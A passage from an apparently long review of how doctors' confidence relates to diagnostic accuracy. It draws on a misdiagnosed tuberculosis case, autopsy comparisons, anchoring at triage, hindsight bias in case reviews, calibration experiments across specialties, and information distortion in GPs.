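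This matters for learning as well as for counting causes. A doctor whose faulty reasoning usually ends well gets little reason to distrust it.

### A patient with "heart failure"

A detailed case can show how a tentative diagnosis becomes a firm one, which statistics on contributing factors can't. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a patient who came to an emergency department with a cough and two months of worsening breathlessness. She had diabetes, high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis. She spoke only Spanish, and her son gave her history without an interpreter. A blood marker for heart failure was high, and a trainee radiologist thought the chest X-ray was consistent with congested blood vessels in the lungs. The emergency resident, a doctor still in specialist training, settled on heart failure and ordered a drug to remove excess fluid.

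There were already reasons to doubt the diagnosis. The woman had been losing weight, her legs weren't swollen, and her son didn't know what she took for her arthritis. Doubt would also have been normal. In research that Mull and colleagues cite, emergency doctors said they were uncertain about heart failure in 31% of the breathless patients they assessed. But the resident told the night doctor that the woman had heart failure and was "being admitted for a heart failure exacerbation".

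The night doctor had six other admissions and nobody to ask, because the emergency resident's shift had ended and the son had gone home. The problem list passed to the day team gave heart failure as the likely diagnosis, described as confirmed by the blood marker and the X-ray, with no alternatives. Those same two findings had suggested heart failure in the first place, so the team had learned nothing new, although the diagnosis now looked as if someone had checked it.

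The day team ordered an ultrasound of the heart, but a cardiologist's reading of it got lost in a queue. Over the next two days the cough and breathlessness continued despite treatment, a failed prediction that should lower confidence.

On the third day, two junior residents read the senior radiologist's report on the X-ray, which mentioned faint, scattered opacities. They suggested to the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, that the patient might have a lung disease instead. The attending dismissed the idea, saying that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, and the residents didn't raise it again. That night her oxygen level got worse. The night team added a steroid, an antibiotic and an inhaled drug to open the airways, which suggests they were considering other illnesses, but the account mentions no change to the diagnosis.

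On the fourth day, three pieces of information led the doctors to reconsider the diagnosis. Old medication lists showed that the woman had been taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system. The lost heart scan was found and was normal. A CT scan of the chest showed countless tiny nodules. Tuberculosis was now among the possibilities the doctors considered, and a culture supported it. By then she was in intensive care, where they also found a large clot in her lungs. She died two weeks later, and an autopsy confirmed miliary tuberculosis, a form that spreads through the body.

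The two residents sensed that the team's reasoning was going wrong. They noticed contrary evidence, connected it to the diagnosis and spoke up, but they had the least authority and their doubt changed nothing. We don't know whether the attending felt any doubt. Mull and colleagues list overconfidence among seven biases in the case because the attending stuck to the diagnosis and dismissed the residents' concerns. But an attending who privately thought heart failure was only 60% likely could have done the same.

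Newman-Toker, commenting on the misdiagnosed brain tumour, suggests that a diagnosis can also survive poor results because doctors tend to be in either a diagnostic or a therapeutic frame of mind. Doctors in a diagnostic frame acknowledge that the diagnosis is uncertain, while those in a therapeutic frame question only the treatment and change the drugs when a patient fails to improve. The night team's response to the falling oxygen level fits the therapeutic frame.

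Poor reasoning was one problem among several. An interpreter, a complete medication list or a promptly read scan might each have led to the right diagnosis sooner. At the hospital's review conference, staff discussed all three but avoided the errors in reasoning. Mull and colleagues think this avoidance is common because people see errors in reasoning as personal. Hospital reviews may therefore understate the role of poor reasoning.

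### Certainty before death and findings after it

Autopsies are firmer evidence than a reviewer's opinion of whether a diagnosis was right, and they can show whether doctors were less often right when they were less sure. In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001) looked back at patients who died in an 11-bed intensive care unit over two years. They sorted diagnoses made before death into three levels of certainty and compared them with the autopsy findings. A conference abstract on the same patients, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), gives the fuller breakdown.

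| Certainty before death | Autopsy fully confirmed the diagnosis | Autopsy found something new that probably wouldn't have changed treatment | Autopsy found something new that probably would have changed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 31.0% | 8.7% |
| Minor uncertainty | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Major uncertainty | 34.2% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

Even when doctors were completely certain of the diagnosis, autopsies found something new in about 40% of patients. Some of these findings may have been additional illnesses rather than errors in the main diagnosis. More worryingly, 8.7% of patients had a missed condition that doctors could probably have treated.

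Podbregar and colleagues reported no significant differences between the groups and concluded that no level of certainty could predict what the autopsy would find. This may be too pessimistic. The percentages imply that autopsies fully confirmed the diagnosis in 35 of 58, 12 of 30 and 13 of 38 patients. A simple chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, and the AUROC is about 0.63, so certainty probably carried some information. For the errors that would have changed treatment, the AUROC is only about 0.53, close to chance. This suggests that the doctors' doubt was least useful for detecting the errors that mattered most to patients, although the estimate is very rough because there were only twelve such errors.

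These figures are harder to interpret because doctors were especially likely to want an autopsy when they were puzzled. Of the 270 people who died, 126 had an autopsy. Among the 16 with a very uncertain diagnosis and no chronic disease, 15 had one, compared with 44% of everyone else.

Examining fewer of the "certain" patients distorts their error rate only if the ones examined differ from the rest. Suppose 100 patients die with diagnoses their doctors are certain of, and 20 of the diagnoses are wrong. If something odd about the illness leads to autopsies for 12 of these 20, but for only 28 of the other 80, the autopsies will show an error rate of 30% instead of 20%, making certainty look less reliable than it was. A missed diagnosis also makes death more likely, so the rates found at autopsy don't apply to the 1,061 patients in the unit who survived.

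Rates also vary widely between studies. *Are autopsy findings still relevant to the management of critically ill patients* (Fröhlich, Ryan and Murphy, 2014), a blinded review of records, found that clinical and autopsy findings differed in 21% of intensive care deaths. The difference might have affected the outcome in only 2.4% of cases. The figure of about 40% from one small unit around 1999 is therefore a poor guide to how often confident doctors are wrong today.

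### What a few words at triage do

Researchers can also look for signs of anchoring across many visits without asking anyone to judge the reasoning. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with known heart failure who had come in short of breath. Before a doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. In 4.1% of cases the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB".

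Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. Ly and colleagues compared visits with and without a mention of heart failure. They adjusted for differences between patients and, in effect, compared visits to the same doctor.

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
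| Had a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

This looks like anchoring because about the same share of both groups turned out to have a clot, as the last row shows. Doctors would have been right to test one group less if the nurse's words had identified patients who were less likely to have a clot. Instead, they seem to have tested less because of those words, even though the danger was just as likely, and to have found some clots later as a result.

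There are other possible explanations. Patients who told the nurse that their heart failure was getting worse may have told the doctor the same thing, in which case the doctor anchored on the patient's account. The nurse may also have known something that the database didn't capture, such as that the patient's legs were swollen. The number of diagnoses is also very small. Before adjustment, only 0.05% of the roughly 4,400 visits in which the record mentioned heart failure, or about two visits, led to a diagnosis of embolism in the emergency department. The margin of error on the 30-day figures also includes a risk about a fifth lower among the patients whose record mentioned heart failure.

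Ly and colleagues think that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes. Still, testing fell by about a third, and that measurement didn't depend on any reviewer's opinion. This drop is the best evidence here that an early label changes what doctors do with real patients, but it doesn't show whether the doctors who skipped the test felt sure or uneasy.

### The trouble with knowing the ending

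Case reviews depend much more on opinion, which hindsight distorts. Reviewers who know the correct diagnosis overestimate how likely it looked at the time, according to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*.

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured how much a case's outcome affects the number of biases doctors see in it. They asked 37 doctors, all members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis, to read eight ambiguous cases and pick out the cognitive biases from a list. Half the cases had endings that implied the diagnosis was right, and the other half had endings that implied it was wrong. The doctors found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

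The specialists also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If specialists can't agree on whether a case contains anchoring or premature closure, counts of how often each bias causes errors will depend heavily on the reviewer.

Supervisors of trainee doctors make a similar mistake. In the experiment *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors in Dutch general practice scored trainees' decisions out of ten in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Most of the supervisors' comments addressed the trainee's process, which was identical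 in both versions.

These results weaken the evidence from case reviews considerably. Graber and colleagues investigated known errors, so knowing the bad outcomes could have inflated their count of cognitive factors throughout. The Dutch review of breathless patients is less exposed to hindsight bias because it included patients who did well. Its researchers argue that hindsight had little effect, since their reviewers also found many faults in cases without an error. But those reviewers still knew how each case had turned out. They found an average of 4.7 faults in cases with a diagnostic error and 1.9 in cases without, a ratio of about 2.5. In the experiment with the eight cases, the outcome alone produced a ratio of about 2. The tasks differed, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but hindsight could account for much of the apparent link between faults and errors.

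Reviewers also disagree about whether there was an error at all. In the Swiss review, two experienced internists read each record in chronological order to limit hindsight. They agreed on 86% of patients, but mostly because both found no error. Before they discussed their differences, both had identified an error in only 18 patients, while the final count of patients with an error was 52.

Hindsight doesn't explain everything. The woman with tuberculosis had weight loss and an X-ray report that didn't fit, and two doctors pointed this out before anyone knew the outcome. Evidence from the time of the case deserves more weight than a bias that someone identifies afterwards.

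### Bias or missing knowledge?

Even a reviewer who ignored the outcome could mistake a gap in knowledge for a bias. A doctor who doesn't know that a disease can begin with a particular set of symptoms will stop at a more familiar diagnosis. The reviewer may call this premature closure because the doctor never considered the disease, although further thought would not have brought it to mind.

One doctor interviewed for the Dutch review had relied on a sputum test that was inconclusive because the sample was taken after the patient had started antibiotics. The doctor explained, "I just started working as a physician and I did not know that yet." Without the interview, this gap in knowledge could easily pass for a failure to question a convenient result. The medical students in the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues also had limited knowledge, and scored poorly even on cases without a distracting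 detail.

Graber and colleagues rarely found faulty knowledge, which counts against this view. However, a doctor who has heard of a disease may still not know how it looks in an unusual patient or how strongly a finding weighs against the alternatives. Notes seldom reveal such gaps, and Marx and colleagues acknowledge that they could only identify causes that someone had documented. They also cite emerging evidence that how doctors organise their knowledge is critical to accuracy.

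If bias causes most diagnostic errors, doctors should benefit from learning to recognise biases and from slowing down, and extra experience shouldn't protect them much. If missing knowledge causes most errors, experience should help, and slowing down should do little for a doctor who lacks the relevant facts. Both causes probably contribute, and they can combine, since a doctor who knows few alternative diagnoses will find it easier to settle on one. Case reviews can't separate the two causes because either can result in the same case notes.

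Bias and gaps in knowledge also differ in whether a doctor could sense the error. A biased doctor knows enough to see that the evidence doesn't fit, and so has some reason to feel doubt. But a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge may think the evidence fits perfectly, in which case there would be no warning sign for better self-monitoring to catch.

### Looking for doubt in the records

The Dutch review comes closest to recording what doctors had been thinking. Zwaan and colleagues interviewed 48 of the 58 residents whose cases contained faults and asked, for example, why they hadn't followed up an abnormal result. They classified 476 faults by cause. In 276, the doctor had acted deliberately without knowing the action was wrong. In just 20, the doctor had known at the time that they should have acted differently. The rest were slips, memory lapses and steps that doctors said they had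 taken but hadn't written down.

On this evidence, when doctors' deliberate actions were faulty, the doctors were about 14 times as likely to be unaware of the fault as to know about it. The true ratio may be lower, because the reviews took place about four months after the patient had left hospital, the interviews came later still, and it is less embarrassing to say "I didn't realise" than "I knew I should have checked". Doctors can also be unaware that an action is wrong without being sure of the diagnosis. One doctor hadn't tested for a pulmonary embolism because "I already had a diagnosis for the patient", which sounds like closure, but another might have felt quite unsure of the diagnosis and still thought the test unnecessary.

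Retrospective evidence can therefore show that a warning sign was available on a certain day and that nobody acted on it, but it is much weaker evidence of what the doctor felt. The same note could come from a doctor who felt no doubt, one who felt a little but judged it too weak to act on, or one who felt a lot but didn't want to reopen the case. Only the first lacks the sense of going wrong that designers of AI agents attribute to experts.

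Newman-Toker proposes that doctors attach a level of certainty to every diagnosis, perhaps as a percentage, and later compare it with what the patient turned out to have. If the doctors in the tuberculosis case had recorded their certainty at each handover, a reviewer could see whether it rose without new evidence and whether it fell when the treatment failed. Newman-Toker suggests a compulsory field for certainty in electronic records, but expects concerns about billing to be an obstacle.

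## Doctors' confidence compared with their accuracy

Case notes lack a record of doctors' doubt, but researchers can obtain one by asking doctors how sure they are before revealing the answer. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies that measured the confidence of medical staff or students in a diagnostic decision. Only 33 of these analysed how well confidence matched accuracy. There was little evidence in those 33 of a good match at any level of experience, and participants were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others.

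Another 24 studies measured both confidence and accuracy but didn't analyse how closely the two matched. The remaining 20 didn't measure accuracy, mostly because there was no established correct answer to compare with, as often happens with real patients. The review didn't grade the studies' quality, so weak studies count as much as strong ones.

Aiyer and colleagues use "calibration" for several measures. Thirteen studies subtracted accuracy from confidence, which is calibration in the strict sense. Eleven compared confidence in right and wrong answers, which is discrimination. Thirteen looked for a correlation, either across one person's cases or across people. A poor result could therefore mean that doctors were too sure in general, that they couldn't tell their right diagnoses from their wrong ones, or that the more confident doctors weren't the more accurate ones. Only the second of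 these would mean that experts can't sense their own mistakes.

### Confidence on easy and hard cases

Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, found a very large mismatch between doctors' confidence and their accuracy. They recruited 118 general internists from an online community of US doctors and gave each one four case vignettes, two easier and two harder. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, describes two of the cases in a podcast about the study. The easier one was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramping pain in the lower abdomen, anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. The harder one was a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and shoulders that hurt when he raised his arms, but no swelling.

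The doctors received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test result. After each stage, they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they said what other help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a quick word with a colleague, a referral or reference materials.

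| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

If a rating of 7.2 means 72% confidence, the doctors were about 17 percentage points too confident on the easier cases and about 58 points too confident on the harder ones. These figures are rough because the doctors may not have used the scale as a probability. However they used it, their accuracy fell by about nine tenths from the easier cases to the harder ones, while their confidence ratings fell by about one ninth.

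The more confident the doctors were, the fewer extra tests they requested. They also seem to have noticed something about the harder cases, since they asked for reference material more often. But *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*, in Scientific American, points out that they didn't ask for more second opinions or referrals. Hardeep Singh, one of Meyer's co-authors, told CRICO that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out". The doctors acted on their doubts to some extent, but they didn't doubt their diagnoses enough.

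The study's 118 doctors each diagnosed two hard vignettes, and about 14 of their 236 final diagnoses (5.8%) were correct. That is too few to tell whether the doctors who got a hard case right were more confident than those who got it wrong. Two vignettes also cover only a few of the things that can make a case difficult.

### How often "sure" meant right

In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Charles Friedman and colleagues gave 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists nine difficult cases each, from a pool of 36. *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right about being* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports that the case summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have revealed the diagnosis. Participants rated from 1 to 4 whether they would seek further help, which the researchers used as a measure of confidence.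 The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list.

Confidence matched correctness in 68% of cases, where participants were either sure and right or unsure and wrong. The students had the best match, which Friedman attributes to their knowing that the cases were too hard for them. Someone who doubted every diagnosis would match whenever the diagnosis was wrong, so the fair comparison is with the match rate that strategy would produce.

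| | Correct diagnoses | Confidence matched correctness | Match from doubting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | about 26% | 78% | about 74% |
| Residents | 44% | 63% | 56% |
| Faculty | 50% | 64% | 50% |

(The students' accuracy is derived from the overall figure of 40%.) Students judged whether they were right about 4 percentage points better than if they had doubted every diagnosis, and faculty did 14 points better. Experience seems to improve self-monitoring on this comparison, although the raw percentages suggest the opposite.

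Today's Hospitalist also reports what share of the mismatches were overconfident, which is enough to work out the full pattern for both groups of doctors. The figures below are per 100 diagnoses.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, sure | 27 | 13 | 68% |
| Faculty, unsure | 23 | 37 | 38% |
| Residents, sure | 22 | 15 | 59% |
| Residents, unsure | 22 | 41 | 35% |

Faculty internists were nearly twice as likely to be right when they felt sure as when they felt unsure, but about a third of their "sure" diagnoses were still wrong. Confidence distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses with an AUROC of about 0.64 for faculty and 0.62 for residents, where 0.5 is chance.

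Friedman wanted to know whether software should offer doctors advice unprompted or wait until they ask. In 13 of the faculty's 50 wrong diagnoses, the doctors did not want help, so software that waited would have given no advice on about a quarter of the errors. He concluded that software should not always wait to be asked.

Unlike Meyer's internists, these doctors were more often underconfident than overconfident. Part of the difference probably comes from how the study measured confidence and accuracy. A doctor can be fairly sure of a diagnosis and still want to check it, especially when the biopsy is missing, and the generous scoring made it easier for a diagnosis to count as correct. Friedman thinks underconfidence can do harm too, because a doctor who seeks unnecessary advice may abandon a correct diagnosis.

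### What raises confidence without raising accuracy

Doctors' confidence doesn't always match their accuracy, because the two depend on partly different things. In a model that Aiyer and colleagues based on 77 studies, accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a doctor gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information.

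In the cited experiments, extra details about a patient made people more confident even when the details had no diagnostic value. People were also more confident when they received all the available information at once than when they had to collect it themselves. Having a large amount of information may feel like having done thorough work. Doctors who gather the facts one at a time may also be more likely to notice which ones are missing, though this explanation is a guess.

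Early suggestions have a similar effect. Clinicians who received a suggested diagnosis found it hard to ignore, were more confident in it and considered fewer alternatives. In one study of radiologists, a false patient history steered both novices and experienced readers towards wrong diagnoses while their confidence stayed relatively high. A correct history given early was associated with higher confidence and higher accuracy. Relying on early information is sensible when the information is good, but good and bad information can produce much the same feeling of confidence. The team treating the woman with tuberculosis for "heart failure" had a confidently worded handover note, and reading it would have felt the same if the note had been right.

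Some diagnostic aids also raise doctors' confidence without making them more accurate. Prompting doctors to look for red flags, which are signs of a possibly serious condition, made them more confident on simpler cases but no more accurate. Seven studies found that images, such as MRI scans or photographs of wounds, increased confidence. Aiyer and colleagues complain that researchers sometimes treat higher confidence as a goal in itself, which could make overconfidence worse.

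When clinicians receive no feedback, they may carry on as if it had been positive. Doctors also express some of their confidence to influence colleagues, who listen more to someone who sounds sure.

By contrast, interruptions, busy shifts and missed handovers are associated with lower confidence. The studies that found this in real hospitals lacked the patients' true diagnoses, so they can't show whether the doctors' confidence fell by too much, too little or the right amount.

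### How an average can hide useful doubt

A French team, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), designed an experiment to separate general overconfidence from doctors' ability to tell their right decisions from their wrong ones. In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, they gave 60 short vignettes to 52 GPs, emergency physicians and neurologists. Every patient had a headache not caused by injury, and the doctor had to decide whether it needed investigation within 24 hours. Half of the cases contained at least one red flag, such as a sudden onset or a stiff neck, which made them urgent under official guidelines. Doctors then marked their confidence on a line from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty).

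The doctors were right 78.6% of the time, but their average confidence was 87.5%, so they were overconfident by about 9 percentage points. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. Their confidence did vary with the quality of their decisions, though, whereas other evidence has suggested that doctors don't know when they are wrong.

| Case | Doctor's decision | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent (right) | 89.0% |
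| Not urgent | Not urgent (right) | 87.7% |
| Urgent | Not urgent (wrong) | 84.2% |
| Not urgent | Urgent (wrong) | 81.7% |

The typical doctor was 4 points more confident when right than when wrong. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much a doctor's ratings normally vary. A drop of 4 is a clear warning if the ratings rarely move by more than 2 points, but is hard to notice if they often move by 15. Lakhlifi and colleagues therefore also used a measure that takes this variation into account. It divides meta-d′ by d′ ("d-prime"), where d′ is how well the doctors' decisions separated urgent from non-urgent cases, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would be enough to explain how informative their confidence ratings were. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings make full use of the information behind the decisions. The doctors' ratio was about 0.6, so their ratings left a good deal of that information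 unused. This ratio is typical of people judging what they see in laboratory experiments, which suggests that the doctors in this study had roughly ordinary human insight into their decisions.

The table also shows that doctors were more confident when they missed an emergency than when they raised a false alarm, although missing an emergency is usually more dangerous. Their confidence averaged 84% when they missed an emergency, so a rule requiring a second opinion below 80% confidence would probably not have applied to many of these cases.

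Doctors with higher average confidence were no more accurate than other doctors (the correlation was −0.07), but each doctor tended to be more confident when right than when wrong. Studies that correlate confidence with accuracy across people can therefore find no relationship even when every participant tends to be less confident when wrong.

The experiment also repeated Meyer's finding in a milder form. Cases with exactly one red flag were much harder than the rest. In the typical one, 58% of answers were correct, against about 87% for cases with none or several, yet average confidence didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Doctors were still surer when they were right, perhaps because their doubt depended more on individual factors, such as whether they happened to recognise a sign, than on what made the case hard for everyone.

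The most overconfident doctors were also the worst at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones. The scale may partly explain this, because a doctor who rates their confidence close to 100% on nearly every decision leaves little room for a difference between the right and wrong ones.

Other groups were also slightly more confident when they were more accurate. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists put the chance that they were right at 61% when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it wasn't. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence on seven cases stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10, while accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the cases was about 0.66,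 so participants tended to be a little surer of the cases that more of them got right. But on the hardest case, which almost two thirds got wrong, their average confidence was still 6.3.

### Does experience help?

Aiyer and colleagues found that doctors' calibration didn't always improve with experience. They report that experienced clinicians seem better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, a skill Meyer's internists lacked. However, the two studies they cite for this are of nurses. Among medical students, calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on tests of medical knowledge. In another study, resident doctors' knowledge had no direct link with their calibration.

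Seniority made no clear difference to the French doctors' confidence or discrimination either. But only 11 of the 52 had 16 or more years of practice, so that study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that experience matters. It measured overconfidence, discrimination and action on doubt separately in 67 medical students, dermatology residents and fully qualified dermatologists. Each participant looked at 50 photographs of skin conditions, chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence and said whether they would do nothing, order more tests, request a consultation or start treatment.

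| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Link between confidence and being right (gamma) | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Link between confidence and choosing whether to act (gamma) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Gamma here is the correlation between confidence and accuracy. It compares each person's right diagnoses with their wrong ones in pairs, ignoring ties, and is the share of pairs in which the right diagnosis had more confidence minus the share in which the wrong one did. The dermatologists' gamma of 0.35 means that they were more confident in the right diagnosis in about 67 or 68 of every 100 such pairs. For the residents it was about 61 or 62, and for the students about 53 or 54, hardly better than the 50 expected by chance.

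Residents and dermatologists didn't differ significantly in accuracy, overconfidence or discrimination. But dermatologists' confidence was much more closely related than residents' to whether they took some action or did nothing (last row). This fits the idea that experience teaches doctors what to do about doubt more than it helps them recognize when they might be wrong. However, the relationship may also reflect actions taken with confidence, because a dermatologist who is certain that a mole is cancerous should act as well.

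Even so, participants correctly identified only 63% of the ten photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with an average confidence of 69%. In 12% of their answers about these photographs, they missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing. They did not have the patients' medical histories or the magnified images that dermatologists normally use, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often patients go home with a missed melanoma.

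Pathologists are useful for the same question because their ordinary work is interpreting images of tissue samples to diagnose disease. In *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, Clayton, Eguchi, Kerr and colleagues (2023) used the area under the curve to measure discrimination in 187 pathologists reading skin biopsies and 115 reading breast biopsies. The review by Aiyer and colleagues counts this among the studies in which experience didn't clearly improve self-judgment. Helm and colleagues note that the pathologists who discriminated better also tended to ask for a second opinion or a similar check on the diagnoses they had got wrong.

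Experience has little effect on calibration, perhaps partly because it raises confidence along with accuracy. If a doctor goes from 44% to 50% correct and becomes 6 percentage points more confident, the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Years of practice without feedback could therefore make a doctor more accurate but just as overconfident.

### Judging yourself and judging one answer

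Doctors may also seem worse at judging themselves than they are because researchers ask them the wrong question. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, distinguish self-assessment, such as asking "How good a doctor am I?", from self-monitoring, the sense, while working on a problem, of whether one can handle it. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* reports that college students in Eva and Regehr's experiments predicted how well they would do on specific questions much more accurately than how well they would do overall.

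Eva and Regehr looked at what people did as well as what they said. Their participants took longer over questions they went on to answer wrongly. When they could skip questions, they skipped the ones they were likely to get wrong, and when they could choose topics, they ordered them to suit their abilities. People who can't say how good they are may still behave as if they know the limits of their knowledge.

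These were trivia questions with nothing at stake. McConnell, Regehr and colleagues (2012), in *Self-monitoring and its relationship to medical knowledge*, looked for the same behaviour in the first part of the Canadian medical licensing exam. Candidates spent longer on questions they first answered wrong, and were more likely both to flag those questions for review and to change their answers. Strong candidates showed all three differences more clearly than weak ones.

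This is some of the best evidence that skilled people notice their mistakes. The candidates acted on their doubts without being asked how sure they felt, and they had every reason to use their time well. It also suggests that knowledge and self-monitoring go together, although other studies found no link between knowledge and calibration. These findings may be compatible, because a candidate can flag the right questions and still be too optimistic overall.

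Exams differ from diagnosis, however, because the question specifies what to decide, and a multiple-choice question also lists the correct answer, so a candidate can hesitate between it and another option. A doctor who has never thought of tuberculosis won't hesitate between it and another diagnosis.

At the end of the headache study, Lakhlifi and colleagues asked the doctors what share of the 60 cases they had got right. They report that the doctors' guesses were about 10 points too low on average, although their confidence in individual cases had been 9 points too high. If so, the same doctors were overconfident or underconfident about the same decisions, depending on how the researchers asked. But this doesn't quite fit the preprint's median guess of 83%, which is above the doctors' accuracy, so the size and even the direction of the effect need checking.

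### Hesitation as a sign of doubt

If wrong answers take longer, a doctor's hesitation could serve as a warning. In the dermatology study, the qualified dermatologists got 80% of their fastest answers right but only 50% of their slowest. Residents got 57% of their slowest answers right, slightly more than the dermatologists, and Helm and colleagues think the residents gained something from deliberating. In both groups, the slow answers probably went wrong because the pictures were hard, not because the doctors thought for longer.

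*Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* compares response time with stated confidence as predictors of accuracy, using 16 datasets from general psychology. Response time carried about two thirds as much information about whether an answer was right as people's stated confidence did. Adding it to stated confidence improved the prediction by about 15%. People's confidence ratings therefore leave out some of the information in their response times, which an observer who timed them could use.

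A quick answer is not reliably a correct one, though, because tempting wrong answers can come quickly too. In the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, students were both faster and less accurate when a misleading detail came first.

### What vignettes leave out

Of the 77 studies, 44 used written vignettes, which are quick enough for a doctor to do several in one sitting. But the choice of cases strongly influences the result.

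Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic with the same symptoms. Eighty have a common disease and 20 have a rare one. A doctor who diagnoses the common disease every time, with 80% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose a researcher who wants both easy and hard cases writes two vignettes about patients with the common disease and two about patients with the rare one. The same doctor, still 80% confident, gets two of the four right and appears overconfident by 30 percentage points. The doctor is just as confident on the two hard cases, where the patients have the rare disease, but gets both wrong, which closely resembles Meyer's result.

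Lakhlifi and colleagues accept that even their own set of cases may include too many tricky ones. The criticism weakens the claim that doctors are wildly overconfident in their daily work. It is a weaker defence of the belief that they notice their errors, because some patients do have the rare disease, and the doctor in the example feels no more doubt about them than about anyone else. It also doesn't explain why the French doctors were as confident about cases with one red flag as about cases with several.

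Vignettes also remove most of the context of a diagnosis. The doctor can't look at the patient, ask another question or wait a day to see what happens, and someone else has already chosen which facts to include. This can make clinicians look better as well as worse. In one study that Aiyer and colleagues cite, nurses were both more accurate and more confident with a case on paper than with a lifelike simulated patient. Asking for a confidence rating may also change the decision, by prompting people to reflect on their reasoning or by distracting them from the case.

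Rating doctors' confidence in a single diagnosis can miss their confidence in how they are approaching it. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low but I am confident in* (2026) reports that doctors often feel uncertain about the final diagnosis but cope better if they trust their approach to finding it. A GP who thinks "I don't know what this is, but I'll see her again on Friday" would get a low confidence score in a vignette study, despite handling the doubt well. A hospital doctor can also handle doubt by asking a colleague. Only one of the 77 studies looked at groups, and it found that a panel of specialists diagnosing dementia was more confident and better calibrated than a single clinician.

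The most serious gap in the evidence on accumulating doubt is that most studies measured doctors' confidence only once, when they gave the diagnosis or shortly afterwards. Only five of the 77 studies measured it earlier. Nearly all of this evidence is therefore about how sure doctors are at the end of their reasoning, and very little is about whether their confidence fell when the reasoning went wrong.

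## What happens to a doctor's doubt as evidence arrives

In a few experiments, researchers gave doctors a case piece by piece and asked how sure they were along the way. These are the most direct test of the assumption about experts, because the researchers choose the evidence and so have some idea of how it should affect confidence.

*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an early study by Oskamp, who asked clinicians to diagnose one patient in several stages, giving them more information each time. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only modestly. The result comes from a single patient, so it may not apply to others, and it doesn't explain why the clinicians became more confident. Later researchers looked for the reason in how doctors interpret each new fact.

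### Reading neutral evidence as support

Information distortion means reading new evidence as more favourable to the answer one currently prefers than it is. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) measured it in 102 GPs in *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*. Each GP read three written cases with two competing diagnoses. In one, the patient was short of breath because of either heart failure or chronic lung disease. The procedure had four steps.

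1. The GP read three facts that strongly favoured one of the two diagnoses. The researchers called these facts the "steer", and steered half of the GPs towards each diagnosis.
2. The GP marked on a scale which diagnosis was more likely, and by how much.
3. Several neutral facts, or "cues", followed one at a time. After each cue, the GP rated how far it favoured either diagnosis and then updated the overall judgment.
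4. In the third case only, the GP then read three cues that favoured the other diagnosis.

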